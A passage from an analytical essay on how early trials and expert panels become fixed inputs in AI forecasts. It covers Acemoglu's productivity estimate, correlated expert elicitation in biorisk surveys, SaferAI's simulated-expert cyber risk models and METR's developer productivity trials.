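| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelance programmers | Building a web server in JavaScript, with GitHub Copilot | 55.8% less time |

The 27% is the simple average of 40% and 14%. It gives equal weight to an online experiment with tasks of 20 to 30 minutes and a workplace study with over ten times as many people. Weighting by precision would bring the average much closer to 14%, but would not necessarily improve the estimate. The main doubt is whether the work in either study resembles the 4,089 exposed tasks the average has to represent, and a larger sample of support agents would not resolve that.

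The two percentages also have different units, because Noy and Zhang measured a cut in time and Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured a rise in output per hour. Solving 14% more problems in an hour means spending about 12% less time on each. If both results are expressed as time saved, the average is 26% and the forecast falls to 0.64%. The correction is small here, but the same mistake would matter more with a larger effect, because a 40% cut in time is a 67% rise in output per hour.

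Acemoglu ignores the changes in quality. Quality improved in the writing experiment and fell slightly in customer support, though the fall was not statistically significant. He notes that the gains went mainly to weaker performers and that the best fifth of support agents gained nothing.

Acemoglu left out the programming result because Peng and colleagues set a very well-defined task for which Copilot had extensive training, and he saw no direct equivalent in other occupations. That reason is fair, and the estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 21% to 89%. Even within programming, METR's later trials with experienced developers gave very different results. But the writing tasks he kept were also short and self-contained, and he places them "on the easy side". An analyst who applied his reason strictly might drop them too and keep only the 14% estimate.

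He does report the results of averaging all three studies, so readers can see how much the exclusion matters. The saving rises to 36% and the forecast to 0.89%.

### Replacing one input at a time

The table changes either the saving or the profitable share and leaves everything else alone.

| Input changed | New value | Source of the new value | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
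| None | | | 0.66% |
| Cost saving (27%) | 14% | Customer support only | 0.34% |
| | 40% | Writing only | 0.98% |
| | 55.8% | Programming only | 1.4% |
| Profitable share (23%) | 11% | Li and colleagues | 0.32% |
| | 33% | Svanberg and colleagues, most favourable change to one cost | 0.95% |
| | 49% | Svanberg and colleagues, bare-bones case | 1.4% |
| | 88% | Svanberg and colleagues, one system for the whole economy | 2.5% |

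The forecast is the product of its inputs, so doubling any input doubles the result, but some inputs have wider plausible ranges than others. Published alternatives span a factor of four for the saving and a factor of eight for the profitable share. A critic who questions only the productivity experiments may therefore be focusing on the wrong input. Acemoglu similarly says that only a larger share of affected tasks would make a sizable difference.

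A rough simulation can combine these uncertainties. Suppose, for illustration, that the exposed share has a 90% range from 10% to 40%, the profitable share from 11% to 49%, and the saving from 14% to 55.8%, all independent and lognormal. The labour share can stay fixed, since replacing it with the national average of 57.6% moves the forecast only to about 0.72%. The productivity gain then has a 90% range of about 0.2% to 2.4%, with a median of 0.7% and a mean of 0.9%. Each of the three varied inputs contributes about a third of the variance.

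About half of the simulated results are higher than 0.66%, so the inputs alone cannot support "no more than". That claim depends on Acemoglu's view that the factors he left out would mostly lower the figure. He mentions slow adoption and the cost of reorganising firms around a new technology. His evidence for slow adoption is that under 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019. The survey behind that figure predates ChatGPT, so a newer one would be better evidence of adoption now.

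He quantifies only one such factor, the difficulty of tasks with no clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a patient. He estimates that about 27% of exposed work is of this kind and assumes a saving of 7% there, which lowers the forecast to 0.53%. The 7% is a guess, set at half of the customer-support result, so the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues enters this version of the forecast twice. Setting the 7% to zero would give 0.48%, so the guess makes little difference.

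### Versions, units and slips

The forecast changed between drafts. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, an April 2024 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes an abstract that put the gain at 0.71%. Acemoglu's current National Bureau of Economic Research working paper and the journal version both give 0.66%. A change in the labour share may explain the difference, because using 57% instead of 53.5% reproduces the earlier figure. The journal dated its advance copy 2024 and the final version 2025, so citations to "Acemoglu (2024)" and "Acemoglu (2025)" can refer to the same evidence.

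The estimated gain from one of the experiments also changed, to 15% in the 2025 journal version of Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study. Using that figure raises the forecast from 0.66% to 0.68%.

The forecast also appears in other units. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that Acemoglu expects AI to add 1.1% to 1.6% to GDP over the decade. This is consistent with the 0.66% productivity gain because firms respond to higher productivity by investing more, which raises GDP further. Acemoglu's simplest conversion divides 0.66% by 0.57 (1 minus capital's share of income) to get 1.16%. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on a discussion forum, quotes a yearly productivity gain of about 0.06%. An analyst who entered one of these figures where a model needed another could be wrong by a factor of more than 20.

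The published text contains a few slips of its own:

- It gives the yearly gain as 0.064%, although 0.66% over ten years is 0.066% a year.
- It once prints the share of GDP affected as 0.046%, when the correct figure is 4.6%.
- After allowing for harder tasks, it gives the GDP gain as 0.90% in one place and 0.93% in two others. The arithmetic supports 0.93%.
- It puts a loss of welfare from harmful uses of AI at 0.072% of GDP in one section and 0.72% in the introduction. The multiplication gives 0.72%.

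None of these affects the 0.66%. But someone who copied the 0.046% into a model would shrink the forecast a hundredfold.

### Objections to the inputs and objections to the structure

Most of the objections so far concern inputs, so a better study could answer them, and a reader can test them by changing a number. One such objection is that Acemoglu treats early systems as typical of a whole decade. The writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, and the support agents received their assistant in 2020 and 2021, well before Brynjolfsson and colleagues published. A forecaster who expects larger savings from later systems can replace the 27% with a figure that rises over time.

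Other objections would remain even if every input were measured perfectly. Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity, and his formula covers two: taking over tasks and helping people with them. It leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, because he thinks generative AI affects different tasks. It also leaves out new products and kinds of work, although he believes new tasks could raise productivity more. Faster scientific research is missing too, because he considers large advances of that sort unlikely within ten years. He made that judgement in 2024 about the period to 2034, and a reviewer should check it against what has happened since.

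Some of the new tasks, such as making deepfakes and automating cyber attacks, may do harm. Acemoglu makes a speculative estimate of this harm, in which AI might appear to raise GDP by 2% while lowering people's welfare by 0.72%. Adding new tasks to the formula might therefore not make the forecast more favourable.

Two of the inputs are also based on different uses of AI. Svanberg and colleagues priced custom systems that replace a worker on a task, while the experiments behind the 27% gave workers an assistant. In the writing experiment that assistant was ordinary ChatGPT, which a firm can buy access to without paying $1.8 million for engineering, so the 23% may be much too low for this kind of use. A firm that did replace its workers on a task would save their whole wage for it, minus the cost of the system, and that saving could easily exceed 27%. Both mismatches make the forecast too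 low. How much too low is unclear because many firms would still have to adapt a general chatbot to their own products and records, as Svanberg and colleagues point out. The support agents' assistant, for example, was a custom tool.

Acemoglu cites a more optimistic forecast from Goldman Sachs, that AI will add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, which compounds to about 16% over ten years. Setting all three uncertain inputs in Acemoglu's own forecast to the top of the illustrative ranges gives a total factor productivity gain of 5.9%, or about 10% in output per worker by the paper's conversion. That is still short of 16%, so the two forecasts must also differ in structure or rely on values outside these ranges.

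The forecast has a good defence. When Acemoglu wrote it, the study of support agents was the only careful one he knew of in a real business, and no one had estimated a profitable share for language models. He limits his claim to ten years, calls accurate estimates of his main inputs "impossible", and says readers should treat the results as suggestive. Anyone who disagrees can find the number to change, which is harder with forecasts that don't show their arithmetic. This defence is weakened because most of the warnings are in the body and footnotes, while the abstract gives a ceiling of 0.66% with no range.

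### The same experiments in official forecasts

Other institutions have built forecasts from the same few experiments. The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) also combines exposure, adoption and the gains measured in early trials, including those on writing, customer support and programming. It estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual total factor productivity growth, roughly four to nine times Acemoglu's figure. Much of the difference comes from the paper's assumption that AI will reach more of the economy within ten years, so the disagreement is again about the share of tasks affected rather than the experiments.

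The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast in September 2025 that generative AI would raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. The group drew on a larger set of studies, took an average labour saving of about 25%, and assumed that this would rise to about 40% in later decades. This approach updates the earlier inputs with newer evidence and no longer treats the first measurements as permanent. But the assumed rise is a judgement and needs its own range.

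The starting values of 25% and 27% partly summarise the same experiments, so they are not fully independent estimates. An analyst who averaged the forecasts from Acemoglu, the OECD and Penn Wharton would count some of the same writers and support agents three times.

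## Asking experts when they have all read the same study

Experts who rely on the same study may give their estimates without mentioning it, so the overlap is harder to see than in forecasts by economists, who usually list the experiments they use. A modeller who finds one trial and then asks ten specialists about the same quantity may think she has eleven pieces of evidence, but she has little more than one if all ten formed their views by reading that trial.

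*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, notes that experts struggle to give informed estimates without any data to start from. Modellers need experts most where data are scarce, which is also where experts are most likely to rely on the same study.

### How a Delphi study works

Expert elicitation often follows some version of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

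1. The organisers define the quantity and give every expert the same briefing.
2. Each expert privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it.
3. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of where the estimates agree, where they differ and what the outliers argued.
4. The experts revise their estimates, and the facilitator repeats the summary if they are still moving.
5. The organisers combine the final estimates, for example by taking the mean or median.

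Three rounds of expert questioning typically take three to four months. A US risk assessment of five nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and took years. Few organisations have the resources to repeat the process, so the first set of answers tends to stay in use.

The common briefing and the circulated summary both make the final estimates more alike. The briefing helps ensure that experts answer the same question, and the summary lets them all learn of something important that only one of them noticed. But a modeller who sees ten similar answers at the end can't tell how much of the agreement the procedure produced.

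### Why ten experts may count as two

Averaging works by cancelling errors. If one expert guesses too high and another too low, their average is better than either guess. Errors that all the experts share do not cancel. Suppose each of *n* experts is equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Then:

**variance of the average = variance of one expert's error × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] ÷ *n***

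Dividing one expert's variance by this figure gives the number of independent experts who would be as accurate as the panel:

**effective number of experts = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]**

| Correlation between experts' errors | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | Limit for any number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

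At a correlation of 0.5, recruiting another 90 people adds almost nothing.

In the mid-2025 laboratory trial, the risk ratio for completing the core tasks was 0.79, with a standard error of 0.61 on the logarithmic scale. If ten experts knew nothing else about the subject and each interpreted the trial slightly differently, their estimates might scatter around 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the same scale. The correlation between any two experts' errors would then be about 0.8, because all ten estimates share the trial's own error.

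A modeller who treats the ten estimates as independent would calculate a 95% interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.95 for their average and conclude that AI makes novices worse. The correct interval is about 0.24 to 2.6, almost the same as the trial's own. The scatter among the experts reflects only how differently they read the trial. If the trial's result was too high or too low, all ten estimates would shift in the same direction, which wouldn't change the scatter.

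Modellers can rarely measure the correlation between experts' estimates, since that would require a set of similar questions with known answers. A high correlation does not mean the experts are bad, because people who have read the same good study should largely agree about what it measured. The better reason to consult experts is that they can supply something the study lacks, such as a judgement of how paid volunteers differ from real attackers.

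### The 2025 survey on AI and epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The survey, a Forecasting Research Institute project, asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's answer was 0.3%.

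Respondents then estimated this probability again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. The experts' median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a demanding laboratory task. In that second case, the median fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their safeguards against circumvention and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen customers and orders.

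The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

This undermines the 0.3% estimate as well as the date. The 1.5% estimate assumed that AI would reach the standard by early 2026. An expert who gives both estimates can't consistently think AI was more than 20% likely to do so, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Group medians need not follow this rule exactly, but the low baseline evidently depended on a belief that the capability was years away.

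Replacing 0.3% with 1.5% would be premature, however, because someone who learns that AI has passed a test may also decide that the test is a poorer guide to danger than they thought. The institute's next survey, which began after the o3 result, again produced a median of 0.3% for a similar event. But it used different wording and different respondents, some of whom may have seen the earlier 0.3%, so its result doesn't disprove the 1.5% or independently confirm the 0.3%.

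The choice of participants may also have made their answers more correlated. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts included staff of biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity. They were well qualified to answer, but they were also likely to have read about the same few experiments, the first of which was the 2023 student chatbot exercise that Peppin and colleagues review.

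### The 2026 survey on the laboratory trial

For its next survey, the institute could compare the experts' forecasts with a measured result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how 77 people forecast, before the laboratory trial's results were known, what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each ratio below is one group median divided by the other.

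| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate, which is true for the two success rates. But a risk model that multiplies by a ratio needs the last column, where the virologists came closest. They overestimated how well novices would do in general more than they overestimated how much AI would help. With only 17 virologists, neither ranking is firm. It is more useful for a modeller to score experts on the quantity her model uses.

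Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Even that small change is uncertain, because the post's main text gives the full sample's original median as 0.3%, while a footnote implies it was 0.2%.

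The survey also asked respondents what they would estimate the risk to be if a repeat of the trial with newer AI found a large effect. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate would be 0.7%, a little over twice the original 0.3%.

A model that multiplied the whole risk by the uplift would show a fivefold increase. The respondents' smaller increase makes sense if novices cause only part of the risk. The question they answered covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases, and better-informed novices would have little effect on accidents in professional laboratories. If only a third of the risk rose fivefold and the rest stayed the same, the total would rise 2.3 times, about what the respondents expected. A trial of novices could not measure how much of the risk novices cause, so the experts' judgment on that point added information.

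### Did they learn, or did they copy?

The risk estimates also moved closer together. In the first survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Parry and colleagues report substantially narrower ranges in the second, and suggest that estimates converged because respondents had seen the trial's result and one another's forecasts.

The trial was new evidence, so respondents who moved towards one another because of it were learning, even if they all learned from the same nine successes. Other people's forecasts mostly repeat what the group already knew. Moving towards them may make an individual's forecast more accurate, but agreement alone doesn't make the group's average more accurate. Respondents received both kinds of information before they revised, so the survey can't show how much each one affected their forecasts. The loss of 12 respondents could also explain some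 of the narrowing, unless both ranges cover the same 65 people.

The experts' median forecast for the AI group in a 2026 repeat of the trial was 7%, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, the size of the original AI group, five successes (6.5%) is the only result in that range. The range is much narrower than the uncertainty in the original result, since 4 successes out of 77 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%, before allowing for any change in AI.

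Forecasters who had expected 27% now agreed closely on a figure just above the one they had been shown. That may be reasonable, since a recent measurement of exactly this quantity is the obvious place to start. Each forecaster may also have been much less certain than the group's agreement suggests. The range from 6% to 7.5% shows only how much their best guesses differed. A modeller who used it as the uncertainty in the success rate would be far too confident, and should use a range at least as wide as the trial's own.

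The risk estimates show less copying. Almost half of the respondents did not change theirs after a result that surprised most of the group, presumably because they thought a trial of novices had little bearing on outbreaks. Anyone citing the survey should treat its forecasts of the trial and its estimates of outbreak risk as different kinds of evidence.

### Nine experts and their simulated colleagues

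SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, published the nine cyber risk models in December 2025. One of them covers ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals steal or lock up data and demand payment. Murray and colleagues had to approach 43 human experts to find nine for this model.

The experts had to convert benchmark scores into inputs for the risk model. They read a description of a benchmark task, assumed that it was the hardest one an AI system could solve, and estimated how that system would change inputs such as the number of attackers. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten inputs at each of five difficulty levels. They did two rounds, with an online discussion in between.

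Some answers suggest that the work was too demanding. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. Another gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average did not reliably give wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range had a mean of 0.38, and was only 0.08 for one expert.

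Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of experts in the other eight scenarios. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary specialists and prompted it to answer as each one. They tested this method on the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the results with the human estimates.

| | Simulated experts compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Chances of success | Within 6% on average, and never more than 15% away |
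| Numbers of attackers and attempts, and damage | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Increase in total risk due to AI | Much smaller, in places by more than a factor of ten |
| Effect of greater AI capability | Total risk sometimes fell, while in the human estimates it always rose |
| Spread of estimates | Narrower, especially for more capable AI |

The close match on chances of success is encouraging, but the total does not match as closely because errors in the other factors are mostly in the same direction and multiply together.

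Narrow ranges can also distort a result. In two of the nine scenarios, expected harm with the AI of late 2025 was lower than in the baseline without AI. This was partly because the simulated experts wrote that current tools hinder skilled attackers, and partly because their estimates often had narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which had a long upper tail. Cutting off that tail lowers the average even if nobody believes that attackers have become less capable.

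Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact numbers for decisions but think the risk models can help to rank priorities. Even a ranking may depend on which language model supplies the estimates. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware exercise with two other language models, asking how many groups would carry out such attacks if AI could solve the hardest task. The baseline was 10 groups, and the median estimate was 30 from humans, 27 from GPT-5.1 and 175 from Claude Opus 4.1.

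### Five personas are not five experts

Lorenz and Fritz are more optimistic than this example suggests. Their simulated panels predicted AI systems' scores on three cyber benchmarks with typical errors of about five percentage points. Repeating the ransomware study cost $11 with one model and $76 with the other. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report, so the two papers are not fully independent assessments of the method.

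Their data nevertheless show that the personas add little variety. In the first round, different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. If these figures roughly capture the two sources of variation, personas on one model have a correlation of about 0.8, and five of them count as about 1.2 independent experts. Even that is an overestimate, because it ignores mistakes that both models make. After the personas had seen a summary of one another's answers, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models barely changed.

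One question shows how such a summary can spread an error. The experts' worksheet listed an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay, and a payment rate of 30%. The human experts estimated how AI would change the $550,000, but four of the five personas on each language model mistakenly multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. On Claude Opus 4.1, the fifth persona correctly started from the full amount and estimated $575,000. After the summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, this persona cut its figure to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. The corresponding persona on GPT-5.1 kept its figure and correctly suggested that the others had mixed up two quantities.

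The worksheet was ambiguous, and after Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every starting estimate was within 6% of $550,000. The same could happen in a human panel. Anonymous feedback prompts an outlier to reconsider, whether that person misread the question or was the only one to read it correctly.

Simulated experts are also an extreme case of shared reading, because every persona on a language model has the same training data. If that data contains an early study and fifty articles repeating it, all five personas may reflect that study. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since the tool estimating the risk is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. They do not reject the method, because few human experts know both AI and the relevant field, but they want it validated and combined with human oversight.

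### How an elicitation becomes a fixed input

A survey of experts can become a fixed input in the same way as a trial. In one survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.5% for 2028 if AI matched a top team on one virology test by early 2026. This can easily be shortened to "experts put the risk at 1.5%", which omits the condition, the year and the range of opinion. The short version also sounds more authoritative than a figure from one experiment because it comes from 46 experts.

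*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic analysis, shows a better way to use such figures. It relies on median forecasts throughout its calculations but also checks how representative they are. For the probability of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of the population, the biology experts' median was 10.25%. About 90% of superforecasters gave a lower figure, and around a tenth gave 0.0%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of panel, but anyone who copies only the median will lose that information.

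SaferAI's models contain a less obvious kind of fixed input, the mappings that convert benchmark scores into risk. An analyst can enter a new AI system's score and within seconds get an estimate that looks current, but the mappings still reflect answers that nine people, or one language model, gave in 2025. Murray and colleagues call these mappings "static", and they also worry about anchoring among the specialists who reviewed the finished baseline models.

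Surveys can share authors and organisers as well as evidence. Williams and colleagues include Luca Righetti, who wrote the GovAI model of bioterrorism, and Emily Soice, the lead author of the 2023 student exercise. Righetti thanks Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute for helping to run the survey for his report. This is normal in a small field and may well improve the work. But if GovAI's estimate and the institute's are similar, a modeller should not treat the second as independent confirmation of the first.

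### Getting more from a panel

It is better to collect experts' estimates before showing them the evidence. The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected before the trial's results are valuable because the trial could not have influenced them. A modeller can use them as a prior and combine them with the result. If she asks afterwards, she risks counting the trial twice. In the earlier worked example, a prior ratio of 2 combined with the trial's 0.79 gave 1.2, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.9. Suppose experts who had read the trial gave 1.2 as their own opinion, and the modeller combined that with the trial again. She would get 1.0, which means no effect, and a narrower interval from 0.50 to 2.1, even though she had added no new evidence.

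If the experts have already read the main study, the modeller can at least ask for their estimates before she circulates a briefing. She should also choose the briefing with care. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models let people with limited training perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks. The panel that saw the laboratory trial tended to lower its risk estimates, but a panel that had read only this study would probably have raised them.

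Asking experts for their reasons and sources can show whether they relied on the same evidence. If eight of ten name the same trial, the modeller knows that their agreement is weak evidence. Reasons can also show that an expert misread the question, as GPT-5.1's did in the ransom example, but they are not a complete record. Claude Opus 4.1's written reasons never mentioned the $165,000 from which most of its estimates started. When Lorenz and Fritz classified 1,862 written reasons from humans and language models, the types of argument explained only about 2% of the variation in estimates beyond what the panel and the question already explained.

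A report should give the spread of estimates both before and after discussion. Lorenz and Fritz recommend the first-round spread as the better signal of uncertainty for simulated panels. To separate learning from copying, organisers could show half of the panel the new result and the other half the group's forecasts, collect revised estimates, and then show each half what the other had seen. This would add one round.

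Before a trial's results are known, experts can record what they would believe if it found no effect, a doubling or a fivefold increase. This prevents them from deciding afterwards that an unwelcome result was irrelevant or that a welcome one was decisive. It also gives the modeller a rule for updating the input without convening a new panel, at least until the experts' other assumptions change. The institute's respondents have already said that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would put the risk at about 0.7%. If a repeat finds that uplift and their estimates stay near 0.2%, the modeller can ask why they didn't change as forecast.

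## Whether rapid capability change makes old inputs more dangerous

Trials and expert panels assess the AI systems of a particular date. Drift occurs when the true value of an input moves away from the measured one, as it may if later systems are better. Even if the laboratory trial of mid-2025 measured its risk ratio perfectly, that ratio could be a poor estimate for the systems of late 2026.

The argument that fast progress makes old inputs more dangerous has four premises:

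1. The input depends on what AI systems can do.
2. AI capability changes faster than modellers update the input.
3. The resulting drift is larger than the study's sampling error.
4. The drift is large enough to change a decision.

The conclusion depends on all four. Whether they hold varies by input, so a modeller has to check them for each one.

### Inputs that AI progress barely affects

People's intentions and physical skills tend to change slowly, whatever happens to AI. Righetti's model of deliberately started epidemics also uses the number of people with biology doctorates and the death tolls of past epidemics, and a new chatbot changes neither. Even in his scenario of much more capable AI, he didn't change his estimate of intention among people with doctorates. Intention and deaths per epidemic contribute most of the uncertainty about that group, so even an up-to-date laboratory trial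 would leave most of it unresolved.

Laboratory success depends on AI, but perhaps less than test scores suggest, because a novice still has to do the work by hand. Experts expected a 2026 repeat of the laboratory trial to find a success rate similar to the original's, though they may have been copying the original result.

An input that changes slowly can also become more important when a fast-changing one rises. In Righetti's model, intention among less expert people matters more once AI has spread laboratory skill. A modeller who found this input unimportant in 2025 should repeat the sensitivity analysis later, even if nobody's intentions have changed.

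### How old a result is when it appears

A study can start to go out of date as soon as researchers have collected their data, and readers see the results months later. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* gives two examples. An Oxford University study of AI health advice tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but OpenAI had upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2 by the time Axios wrote about it. A study of AI therapy led by a Brown University researcher used models such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

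Two hand-picked examples show that this happens, but not how often. A finding isn't false just because the model tested was old. The Oxford researchers traced most of the wrong advice to how people asked their questions, a problem that a better model may or may not solve.

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) identified 4,609 clinical studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Only 1,048 used real patient data, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of all the models evaluated. These figures don't cover how old the models were, so they don't measure the lag. But with so few trials, a risk modeller who rejects one because it tested an outdated LLM will often find no newer trial to use.

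Standard tests also become outdated. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. They argue that annual assessments will be too slow if AI reaches transformative capabilities in the late 2020s.

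The second premise is therefore plausible wherever measurement takes a year or more, but less plausible for quantities that somebody measures repeatedly, such as the effect of AI on programmers.

### METR's two developer trials

From February to June 2025, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them faster. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

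| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time per task with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates lie outside the first trial's interval, which is consistent with drift larger than sampling error. For the returning developers, the time ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.82, a drop of 31%. The 95% interval for that drop would be about 5% to 50% if the two results were independent, but they are not fully independent because the same ten people took part in both trials. Each later interval also includes slowdowns of up to 9%. Even so, an analyst who still used a 19% slowdown in early 2026 was probably wrong about both the size and the direction of the effect.

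METR considers the second result unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from it. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand.

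Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and 50% on the other half, and all the tasks take equally long without AI. The average saving is 27.5%. If the programmer submits only the first kind of task to a trial, it will measure a saving of 5%, however carefully the researchers randomise.

For this reason METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup. This is uncertain because other problems could have biased the estimates in either direction. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, and some produced work of different quality with and without AI. METR also caused some of the selection by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

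The input therefore became harder to measure as AI use spread. METR is considering higher pay and shorter trials, either of which might persuade more people to work without AI. METR could also set the tasks itself, as Hong and colleagues did. Developers could then no longer choose which tasks to submit, but they could still decline to take part.

Even with full cooperation, the comparison would still have a problem. In a comment about the first trial on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, one of the trial's authors points out that long experience with AI might make people worse at programming without it. The measured speedup would then rise even if AI had not improved.

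Posts about the second trial have already dropped some of its caveats. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from ten people, and its interval includes no effect. It also measures time saved, and taking 18% less time would mean getting 22% more done per hour.

A reanalysis suggests how much the missing tasks might matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, finds a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. Assuming that half of the data were missing and resembled the most favourable cases, TFD gets a speedup of about 20%. TFD chose values that lean towards a large speedup and does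 not present 20% as a best guess.

### Measuring without a trial

METR then tried other methods, including a survey of 349 engineers, researchers, academics and other technical workers from February to April 2026 (METR 2026). Depending on the question, the median respondent said that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. The median estimate for speed was a threefold increase. METR considers value the more useful measure, because people may use AI to quickly finish extra tasks that were hardly worth doing.

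Surveys like this probably overstate the gain. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value.

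The change in the multiplier over time may be more useful than its level. On one question, the median estimate was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. If people exaggerate by the same proportion for both dates, the exaggeration cancels out, and the multiplier is doubling about every 19 months. But respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory a year later, so even this rate is uncertain.

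METR researcher Kwa (2026) used records of output instead of opinions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI gave no help with the rest. A standard economic formula then gives:

**increase in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 = 2.8**

He settles on about 2.5 after allowing for differences between kinds of code, and notes that others at METR disagree with him.

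Kwa reuses an early study carefully in one of his adjustments, which accounts for AI's tendency to write longer code for the same result. His only measurement of this came from ten developers in the early-2025 trial, whose AI-assisted tasks contained 1.83 times as many lines, with an interval of 1.22 to 2.57. He reports the interval, calls the central value "sketchy", and says it came from much older AI. Using 1.83 lowers the simple estimate from 2.8 to 2.1, and using the ends of the interval gives about 1.8 and 2.6.

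The assumption about coding time matters even more. The formula gives 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they used to spend 70%. Kwa keeps the share at 50% throughout and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

For the newest estimate, which covers a whole company, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A modeller can record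 the estimate's date, interval and caveats, but cannot check much of the evidence behind it.

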